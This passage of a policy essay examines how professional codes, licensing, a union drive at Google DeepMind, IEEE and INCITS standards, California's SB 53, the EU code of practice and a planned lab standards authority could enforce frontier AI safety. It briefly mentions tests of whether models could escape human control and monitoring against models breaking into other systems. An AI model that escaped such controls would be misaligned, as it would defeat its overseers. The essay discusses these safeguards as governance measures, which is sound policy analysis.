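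If a member at a frontier lab ignored this, the ACM could expel them and bar them from its conferences. They would keep their job and could still present research at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences that neither society runs. The ACM would also struggle to prove the breach, since it cannot demand a lab's test records.

A professional code may do more to protect an employee who obeys it. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company, resigned after opposing development of a medicine containing saccharin, which researchers then suspected of causing cancer. In her case, the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted in 1980 that dismissing someone for obeying a professional code can sometimes be unlawful. Pierce still lost, because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research.

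A computing society could therefore help its members by specifying which acts break its code, such as approving a model's release after managers have cancelled a promised test of whether it could help someone make biological weapons. This would be less useful in California, where courts look for public policy in statutes and regulations, so an employee there would do better to rely on SB 53.

### Refusal by anaesthesiologists and psychologists

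Doctors have more power to refuse work than programmers do, because an employer often cannot replace them with someone unlicensed. Executions by lethal injection tested that power. Most states used three drugs in sequence to make the prisoner unconscious, paralyse him and stop his heart. If the first drug failed, he could suffocate in agony without being able to move, so some states wanted an anaesthesiologist's help.

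In February 2006 a federal judge ruled that California could execute Michael Morales by its three-drug lethal injection only if an anaesthesiologist made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend but withdrew hours before the scheduled execution, when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke. The judge also allowed the state to use a single drug if a licensed professional injected it, but the state could not find anyone to do it. California has not executed anyone since, although further litigation and Governor Newsom's 2019 moratorium are also responsible.

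Under a policy that took effect on February 15, 2010, the American Board of Anesthesiology may revoke the certificate of anyone who participates in a lethal injection. The board is a private body that certifies specialists. A doctor can hold a state licence without its certificate, but most hospitals require their anaesthesiologists to have one, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

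The American Board of Anesthesiology said in *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) that it takes no position on the death penalty but does not want patients to confuse "the executioner with the anesthesiologist". The American Medical Association had opposed doctors' involvement in executions for decades. However, no medical body had previously threatened a penalty as harsh as decertification, according to KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections*.

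Some critics of the policy agreed that doctors should stay away from executions. Stephen Smith, president of the Missouri Society of Anesthesiologists, told Missourinet (2010) that he objected to punishing a doctor for a legal procedure. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) describes a similar argument by two ethicists, who thought that a private medical group could expel such a doctor but that revoking certification went too far. A computing society that punished members for lawful work on a dangerous model would face the same complaint, and its members would probably disagree more about whether the work was wrong.

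There is little sign that the policy stopped executions. Amnesty International USA predicted that states could do without anaesthesiologists or change their procedures. States carried out 46 executions in 2010 and 43 in 2011, and could use other staff, including paramedics, nurses and other doctors. In 2008 the US Supreme Court had already approved Kentucky's procedure, in which a phlebotomist and an emergency medical technician inserted the needles. In 2009 North Carolina's highest court ruled that the state medical board could not punish doctors for attending executions, because state law required a doctor to be there.

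Drug manufacturers caused the states more trouble from 2011 by refusing to supply drugs for executions. Several states switched to other drugs, and Alabama began executing prisoners with nitrogen gas in 2024.

Military interrogators also found substitutes when a profession refused. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association and the American Medical Association told doctors not to take part in interrogating detainees. The Pentagon responded by favouring psychologists, whose association still let them advise interrogators. In July 2015 an independent investigation found that officials of the American Psychological Association had colluded with the Defense Department to keep its ethics rules loose. The next month the association's council voted 156 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations.

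This time the military complied. By the end of 2015 General John Kelly, who was responsible for the prison at Guantánamo Bay, had ordered psychologists to withdraw from a wide range of work with detainees. Military psychologists need a state licence, and many state boards enforce the association's code, so staying could have ended their careers. But the military lost little by complying. President Obama had banned brutal interrogation methods in 2009, and interrogators could question the remaining prisoners without a psychologist.

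### Whether lab staff could refuse

California could not execute Morales because a court had required a credential and nobody who held it would do the work. Other states could carry out executions without it, so the same refusal achieved much less there. Frontier labs are more like those other states, because no law requires a particular qualification to train a model, test it for dangerous capabilities or approve its release, and customers do not ask for one. If every member of the ACM refused to work on a model, a lab could lawfully give the work to non-members.

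A lab's staff can have power simply because their skills are scarce. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had no licence or union, but OpenAI could not have replaced them. Many also had a financial reason to act, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. No lab's staff are known to have made a similar threat over a safety test.

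Even a successful refusal at one company may only move the work to another. In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google gave up the contract. Palantir later became one of the programme's main contractors. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that Anthropic was the only leading lab to refuse a Pentagon deal like the one Google signed in April 2026. OpenAI and xAI accepted similar contracts, while the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

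AI may also make researchers easier to replace. Models already write most of the code at leading labs and do a growing share of the research. If 50 researchers refused to work on a dangerous model, their lab might soon be able to finish it with a few willing colleagues and many AI agents.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) quotes DeepMind employees as saying that they want to unionise before companies claim to be able to replace them. Refusing to do the work would probably remain effective longest where a lab has legal or commercial reasons to need a person's judgement, such as an outside reviewer's opinion on whether a model is safe to release.

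### Proposals to license AI practitioners

A legislature could create the credential requirement that labs now lack. In May 2023, Altman proposed to the US Senate that companies be licensed, but others have proposed rules for individuals. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma argues that AI engineers should need a licence, follow professional standards and face malpractice claims if they fall short. BCS, the British society for computing professionals, called in 2024 for everyone in a high-stakes AI role to be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics.

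A licence would give engineers a reason to refuse unsafe work and make it harder for a lab to replace those who refuse. Discipline by the licensing body would also still apply after an engineer changed employers, whereas a lab's internal rules stop applying to anyone who leaves.

The ACM's old objection applies at least as strongly to AI. Researchers do not agree on how to make highly capable models safe, so an exam might certify knowledge that nobody has. Hundreds of people contribute to a model, and it would be hard to decide whose mistake let it help someone make a weapon. A licence could also keep out self-taught researchers, including good safety researchers, and labs could move some work abroad. Such rules can also be unpopular with the industry. In 2023 Alberta exempted software engineers from its restrictions on the title "engineer" after technology companies complained that the rules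 made recruitment harder.

A narrower licence would avoid some of these problems. Legislators could leave most researchers unlicensed and require a licensed assessor to sign the safety report on each frontier model before release, as an engineer seals the plans for a bridge. If the assessor refused, the lab could not give the job to an unlicensed colleague, but it could look for a more compliant assessor. The licensing board would therefore need the power to inspect the tests and punish careless approvals. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such a signature.

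### Antitrust limits on a profession's own rules

A professional society could write stricter rules without waiting for a legislature, but antitrust law limits what those rules can cover. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code once barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would encourage cheap and dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against it. A profession may defend a rule by showing that it promotes competition, but cannot rely on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", even when it believes safety is at stake.

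This is awkward for AI safety, because a common argument for slowing development is that competition makes labs careless. Suppose a society of AI researchers forbade its members to work on any model above a certain size. A lab that lost staff could call this a boycott, and the society could not defend itself by arguing that the race between labs was dangerous.

The society would be safer if it published a testing standard, certified members who followed it and let each lab decide whether to hire them. It would still have to supervise its committees, because *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) made such societies liable for volunteers who misuse their authority.

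A state licensing board has more protection, though the North Carolina dental board lost it. Six of the board's eight members were dentists elected by other dentists. The board sent letters to teeth-whitening businesses after dentists complained about them, mostly over low prices and rarely over injuries. The Supreme Court explained in 2015 that a state supervisor must review the substance of such a board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market.

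An AI licensing board run by employees of the largest labs would need the same supervision. Otherwise, a start-up under investigation could argue that its rivals were trying to shut it down. Legislators could avoid the problem by giving most seats to people outside the industry, but the board would then need to hire technical staff who understood the tests.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

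These antitrust limits largely do not apply to a union of lab employees. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The following week, DeepMind staff in London began trying to form what Nolan describes as the first union at a frontier lab. Only staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union could vote on whether to request recognition, and 98% of those who voted were in favour.

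The members wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US Defense Department and the Israeli military. They also wanted it to restore its promise, dropped in February 2025, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) lists further demands for an independent ethics body and a right for employees to refuse certain projects on moral grounds. In an article on ZNetwork, a DeepMind employee said the union would also seek assurances about redundancies caused by automation.

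Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the state conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If talks fail, a union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to compel recognition. *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that, since April, a union has needed only a majority of the votes cast. Before that, it also needed the support of 40% of the workers it wanted to represent. Steinhorn reported on December 1 that a vote among about 1,200 London staff was approaching.

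The union has not yet won any of its demands on military work. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google also let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, but Google did so after a new law gave unions a right of access.

Google has made one concession that could help people warn about dangerous models. DeepMind's contracts contained a lifetime ban on researchers disparaging the company. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had taken part in the union effort, resigned over DeepMind's military work and made the ban public. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported in November that Google would remove the ban for new hires but leave existing contracts unchanged. By December, according to Steinhorn, the company was considering amending those too.

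Liguori's public campaign was probably the main cause, though the union drive may have added to the pressure. OpenAI had similarly released most former employees from non-disparagement terms in 2024 after press reports exposed them. British law voids any clause that prevents a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, such as reporting a danger to the right regulator. But a researcher who criticises a lab's safety culture in a newspaper may not have that protection.

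If the union wins recognition through the statutory process, Google will only have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to discuss more. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's managers are already relying on that limit. The union would need some other way to make Google negotiate about ethics.

The campaign's plans include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini. British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as working conditions or who does which work. A strike for the right to refuse an assignment would therefore be easier to defend than a strike to end the Pentagon contract, which might be unlawful.

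The union has published no demands about dangerous-capability tests or the security of model weights. A right to refuse would protect a tester who declined to approve a rushed assessment, but her manager could give the work to someone else. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might seek a place in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. A place in deployment decisions could directly affect frontier safety if it came with access to test results and the power to delay a release.

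Staff at American labs might ask for this sooner. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's existential risk than about military contracts, and that some Anthropic employees are becoming interested in organising. But an American lab could generally refuse to bargain over its safety tests, and only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. Many lab employees also own shares in their company, so a union that delayed a release might cost its members money.

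## Engineering standards: from voluntary document to duty

An engineering society can write one standard for every lab, whereas a union contract at Google DeepMind would bind only Google. Labs do not have to follow the standard at first, but legislators, customers, insurers and courts can later make it hard to ignore, as they did with the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The IEEE, which has more than 400,000 members, has started many AI standards since 2023 but does not appear to have finished one on severe risks from frontier models.

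### How engineers agree on a standard

Engineers who wanted a standard for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would need one of the IEEE's standards committees to sponsor the project. The committee would ask the Standards Board to authorise it, explaining its scope and purpose. If the board agreed, the engineers would have four years to finish, though they could ask for more time.

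A working group would write the draft at meetings open to anyone with an interest, and participants would have to disclose their employers. *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022), a guide from the IEEE Standards Association, estimates that drafting takes from six months to more than three years. The group could write a standard, which contains mandatory requirements, a recommended practice, which sets out what the IEEE prefers, or a guide, which only suggests options. Even the mandatory requirements apply only to companies that want to claim they meet the standard.

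A separate group then votes on the draft, which usually takes another six months to a year or more. Under IEEE SA rules, three-quarters of the group must return a ballot, and three-quarters of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. Votes against count only if the voters explain their objections. The drafters must answer every comment, and if they change anything substantive, the group votes again. Outsiders can comment during a 60-day public review.

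No interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the voters, so lab employees cannot approve a weak standard alone. But a draft needs 75% support, so lab employees with a third of the votes could block a strict one. Voters also choose their own category, and a consultant who works mostly for labs might register under "general interest". Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, trace balance rules like this cap partly to antitrust law. They found that standards bodies have no generally accepted definition of balance and apply the idea in very different ways.

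Finally, a review committee checks that everyone followed the procedure. According to IEEE SA's *Gaining the Final Approval*, the committee does not judge the technical content. A test for biological weapons risk could pass this check and still miss a dangerous model.

### How the boiler code gained force

In March 1905 a boiler explosion at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. After another explosion in nearby Lynn the next year, Massachusetts created a board to write boiler rules. Ohio adopted its own rules in 1911. Manufacturers now risked having to build a different boiler for each state they sold in, so ASME appointed a committee to write a single code. States and cities then adopted the code by law, and in 1919 their chief inspectors formed a national board to enforce it consistently.

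That board estimates that 1,300 to 1,400 boilers exploded each year around 1910. It counted 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in the ten years to 2001, about twice as many as the Brockton explosion killed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts explosions and the other counts deaths, and the early records were incomplete. Better steel and welding also made boilers safer, and many factories replaced steam engines with electric motors. The code deserves some of the credit for the improvement, but nobody can say exactly how much.

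Insurers put pressure on boiler owners before the states did. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it covered, and an owner who ignored its advice could lose the policy. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a lab that didn't follow a testing standard. But Hartford could learn from thousands of explosions, whereas no insurer has a record of pandemics caused by AI. In 2025 some American insurers responded to uncertainty about AI by seeking permission to exclude AI claims from their policies. Insurers also cap what they pay, so one that owes at most $1 billion has little reason to care whether a catastrophe would cost $10 billion or $100 billion.

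Customers can make a standard binding by writing it into their contracts. A bank might buy a model only from a lab with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and keep records, but it sets no level of danger at which a lab must withhold a model. A government that bought AI for its army or hospitals could demand something stricter.

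Courts can also rely on a standard that no law or contract requires. In a negligence case, a jury asks what a reasonably careful company would have done, and a consensus standard is good evidence of that. A hospital suing an AI lab over an AI-assisted cyberattack could ask why the lab had skipped a test that its industry recommended.

A company can follow common practice and still be found negligent. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges that sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have warned them to stay in port. Most other tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court decided that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt them. Still, a weak AI standard could help a lab in court, because jurors might accept compliance with it as proof of reasonable care.

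### The Hydrolevel case

In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small company, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel's version cut off the fuel after a brief delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay was acceptable.

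ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who prepared the reply himself. The reply implied that such a device might be unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value.

In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable, although the society had not approved the scheme or profited from it. The Court wrote that a body like ASME can be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity". The society had given its volunteers authority to speak in its name, and customers believed them because of its reputation.

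An employee of an AI lab could abuse a committee seat in the same way, for example by interpreting a testing standard so that a rival's cheaper method failed. The rival could then sue, but antitrust law would help much less if all the labs agreed on a test that was too easy, because none of them would lose business. The people at risk from a dangerous model would have no comparable claim until it harmed them. To prevent this, a professional society would need to pay independent experts to sit on the committee.

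### The IEEE's work on large models

Most of the IEEE's AI projects aim to make products easier to build, compare or connect. The IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* lists shared terminology, common interfaces and frameworks for governance and risk among the committee's priorities. IEEE 3378, IEEE SA's *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* (2025), specifies the tasks that large models can support and how to measure their performance. IEEE 3549, IEEE SA's *Standard for Inference Optimization Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), is about running models efficiently.

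Even a project with "cybersecurity" in its name may have little to do with dangerous capabilities. IEEE SA's *Standard for the Functional Requirements for Cybersecurity-Specific Large Language Models* describes models that help staff analyse security data, not tests of whether a model can attack a computer system. The society's new AI projects included ones on data quality in mineral exploration and the safety of "smart" jaw devices, according to the approvals IEEE SA (2026) published for June to September.

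P3953, a project authorised in February 2026, does address chatbot safety. IEEE SA's *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence* will include ways of getting help to users in a crisis, which was also the concern of the psychologists and bereaved families. But its scope excludes people who deliberately use a model to commit crimes, such as launching cyberattacks or making weapons, so a company could meet the whole standard without testing for such uses.

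P3396, a recommended practice on AI risk and safety, has a broader scope. Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025) explain the thinking behind it in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*. They distinguish between risks in how a company builds or operates a system and risks in what the system produces, and argue that rules for generative AI should concentrate on what it produces. They sort a model's outputs into perceptions, knowledge, plans for action, and "control tokens", which give access to resources or direct their use. Their examples of harm are deception, misinformation, unsafe recommendations and security breaches.

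Instructions for making a pathogen would count as knowledge or a plan under this scheme, so the finished document could cover them. But the emphasis on outputs covers only part of frontier safety. Someone who steals a model's weights exploits how the lab stores them, regardless of what the model outputs.

IEEE SA has finished IEEE 2863, its *Recommended Practice for Organizational Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gives boards of directors principles, processes for applying them, and case studies on what to do when principles conflict. It is meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI, so a supermarket and a frontier lab could both follow it. The IEEE's summary mentions "responsible, ethical and accountable" AI but not catastrophic risks, dangerous-capability tests or the security of weights.

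P3395, IEEE SA's *Standard for the Implementation of Safeguards, Controls, and Preventive Techniques*, is the closest match to frontier safety. Its listed subjects are malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and "rogue AI's", which are the four headings of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper from the Center for AI Safety. The IEEE authorised the project in September 2023. It had not approved P3395 or P3396 by its September 2026 meeting, and their four-year limits expire in 2027.

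The P3395 group consists of volunteers, and its chair, Marina Cortês, is based at an astrophysics institute in Lisbon. *AI Horizon Scanning* (Cortês, Liddle and colleagues, 2024) discusses disinformation, privacy and the danger that a fault in AI software could spread through critical infrastructure. None of the ten people who wrote it listed a frontier lab as their affiliation. This gives them independence, but they complained that companies keep much of the data on their AI projects secret. They would find it hard to specify how a lab should test for biological weapons without seeing how such tests work now.

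### Standards and the pace of new models

The IEEE authorised the 3378 evaluation standard on June 29, 2023, and approved it on September 10, 2025, more than 26 months later. In that time, OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5. IEEE 3549 took almost 18 months, from December 11, 2024, to June 4, 2026. A recommended practice on evaluating chatbots took about 39 months, according to the dates in AI Standards Hub's *Recommended Practice for The Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue System Capabilities* (2025). The governance practice, IEEE 2863, took more than six years. In October 2025, the committee that reviews projects recommended extending the project's deadline to the end of 2026, according to IEEE SA (2025).

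OpenAI published release documents for GPT-5.6 in August 2026, GPT-6 in October and GPT-6.2 in November. At that pace, it would make at least nine releases during even an 18-month standards project. The company also began rewriting its safety framework within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in in July. If engineers had proposed a monitoring standard in July and worked as fast as the 3549 group, they would finish in early 2028.

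In ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026), Mohsen Seifi, a vice president of the standards organisation ASTM, also said that AI is outpacing the infrastructure for standards. The report recommends a more agile way of writing standards. The IEEE already allows "trial-use" standards, which expire after three years and suit very new technologies, but they still have to go through the usual ballot.

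The delay matters more for rules that date quickly, such as a list of questions a model must refuse to answer, which could be obsolete within months. A requirement that testers give a model the tools a determined attacker would use, and that someone outside the product team review the results, could remain useful for years. Much of the delay also comes from relying on volunteers to draft standards. The IEEE estimates that a group that drafted quickly and met little opposition could finish in about a year, so funding full-time drafters might help more than changing the voting rules.

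### INCITS 594 and the frontier labs

In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies in the United States, invited people to work on a standard specifically for frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a framework for every stage of managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. No draft of the standard, which has the working name INCITS 594202x, appears to have come out since.

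INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, operates under a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, and is not a professional body. Its members are mostly fee-paying organisations. Industry, government, universities and civil society can all take part in the new project. An engineering society could send a representative but would have no special authority over the text.

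The labs have an interest in the project through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the standard in ANSI's announcement. ANSI also chose him to moderate a session on the standard in Denver in July, with speakers from Microsoft, the University of California, Berkeley, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. This shows that the labs' own organisation supports the standard, but not that it proposed the standard or controls the drafting.

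There are good reasons to include the labs. They know how their tests work and which security measures are practical, and a standard that all of them followed would ease their worries about competition. They are also planning a standards authority of their own. But they might only write down what they already do. A standard that only required labs to "identify, assess and manage" severe risks would change very little. To be useful, it would have to specify, for example, how long testers get with a model before release, what tools they may use and which results require a delay.

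The federal government is unlikely to take over drafting the standards. In a 2024 plan for AI standards, NIST described the government as "just one among many participants" in a system that the private sector leads. Congress or a state legislature would have to decide whether to make the standards compulsory.

### What SB 53 requires labs to do with standards

California law already gives standards a small role. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The law names no standard and does not require developers to adopt any.

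A lab could therefore write that it reviews new standards every year and adopts those it finds useful. It would then have to carry out the review, but could reject every standard. Another lab might promise to follow INCITS 594, once it exists, in every test for biological weapons. It would then risk a penalty if it left out part of a test.

A lab that names a voluntary standard in its framework turns that standard into a legal duty, but only for itself and only until it amends the framework. It must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

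Labs have little reason to make such a promise while so few suitable standards exist. A detailed standard could give outside reviewers of risk reports the established procedures that Anthropic has said they lack. No lab is publicly known to have changed a dangerous-capability test because of an IEEE standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that Congress should go further by letting federal agencies start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. This would close the largest gap in California's approach, which lets labs choose whether a standard applies to them. The agencies would still need enough expertise to recognise a weak standard.

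Supporters of California's SB 53 value its flexibility. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, since they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The aim is to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. Illinois and New York have since adopted similar frameworks, so a standard that labs cite in California could also matter in other states.

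Standards could also affect which models and companies SB 53 covers. Each year the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions that set the law's scope. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the updated definitions should reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". An engineering society could therefore influence who has to follow the law by publishing a better measure of a model's capability than the computing power used to train it, though the legislature would still have to act on the department's advice. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

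The law may also help plaintiffs in negligence cases. In the legislative findings reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding creates no duty by itself, but a person harmed by a model could cite it together with a consensus standard and ask why the lab did less than the standard called for.

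### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act gives some standards much more force. The European Commission can ask European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard" for part of the law. Once the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with that part of the law. A company may choose another method, but it then has to prove that the method is good enough, so most companies would rather follow the standard.

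The Commission's 2023 request for AI standards covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, not general-purpose models. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline. That November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because companies did not yet have the standards they needed to comply.

For frontier labs, the EU relies instead on a code of practice. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, taking about eight months less than the IEEE's 3549 group. Around 1,000 people and organisations could comment on the drafts but did not vote on the text. An engineering society could therefore submit a proposal but, unlike in an IEEE ballot, could not block the code or insist on an answer to every objection.

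Labs that sign the code's chapter on safety and security agree to assess whether their most capable models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks, and whether the models could escape human control. They must also protect model weights, report serious incidents and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

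Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU. A company that refuses to sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them on these companies from August 2026. For a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

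Under the Act, labs can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models replaces it. The committee that writes that standard could make the code's tests more precise or let labs do less. Engineers who want to influence the standard would have to join the committee through their national standards bodies, where the labs can also send people.

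## The labs' planned standards authority and the auditing profession

Labs are free to ignore engineers' standards, even those that took years to write. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would reportedly also decide who is qualified to audit a lab. No accountancy body is known to be involved in the plan, although accountants have checked companies' claims on behalf of outsiders for more than a century.

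### What the labs have confirmed

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release, with industry paying most of the cost. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei roughly agreed that month on the need for outside testing and a body that could certify compliance and limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

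On September 15 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In a policy statement the same month, OpenAI promised to build a voluntary standards effort "with or without government support".

Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Its *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on September 24 that the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The authority's name is tentative.

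According to a fuller summary of that report on a Chinese financial site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the authority would support outside testing before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also specify how labs should carry out their existing promises and set qualifications for independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted that it had enough resources.

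The three labs had originally wanted a partnership with the government. The White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected to new rules. Officials then told the labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

The planners discussed several well-known people for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. They had not yet approached everyone on the list. The account of these plans mentions no professional body as a partner or a source of candidates.

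The authority does not appear to have launched by early December. Its membership rules were undecided in September, so an engineering society or accountancy institute could still ask for seats on its board, or on whatever panel certifies the auditors.

### What FINRA can do that a voluntary body cannot

The labs are modelling their planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it through fees. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers the labs' authority would have.

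FINRA gets its power from federal law, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A firm that FINRA expels therefore has to close most of its business. FINRA can also bar a broker from working for any member firm if she refuses to hand over her emails with clients. The labs' authority could expel Google if it refused to hand over the results of a biological-weapons test, but Google could still train and sell Gemini.

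The government also supervises FINRA through the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the commission had reviewed the decision, because the court found that a private body probably cannot lawfully use that power unsupervised.

This supervision largely protects FINRA from antitrust suits. Three competing labs that agreed on when to hold back a model would have no such protection, and the Supreme Court ruled against the engineers' society in 1978 that safety does not excuse an agreement to limit competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". The authority would face less antitrust risk if it published tests and let each lab decide what to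 release, but then it could not stop a dangerous release.

Labs could give the authority more power by signing contracts that an arbitrator could enforce, as Hollywood studios do with the guilds. Large customers could also refuse to buy from a lab without the authority's certificate. None of the reports mentions such terms.

### The White House's Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of checks.

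Each company must monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team must confirm that these controls work. The company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent board committee receives reports from both the internal team and the external reviewer.

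Accountants would recognise this arrangement. The IIA (2022), the professional body for internal auditors, promotes a "Three Lines Model" that separates the staff who run a company's controls from the internal auditors who review them. The board committee resembles a listed company's audit committee. COSO, a group sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations, includes hiring and paying the external auditor among such a committee's responsibilities. A safety committee with that power could stop managers from replacing an auditor who gave them bad news.

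The resemblance does not show that any accountancy body helped write the commitment. The commitment's passage on outside checks mentions no professional standard, and because it uses the word "evaluator", a lab could hire someone from outside accountancy. A lab also decides what its controls are "intended" to do, so an evaluator could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended.

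Trump called the labs' commitment "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the voluntary approach as a positive step in many ways but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The commitment might still have some legal effect. A lab could be sued for misleading investors if it falsely told them it had passed an independent audit.

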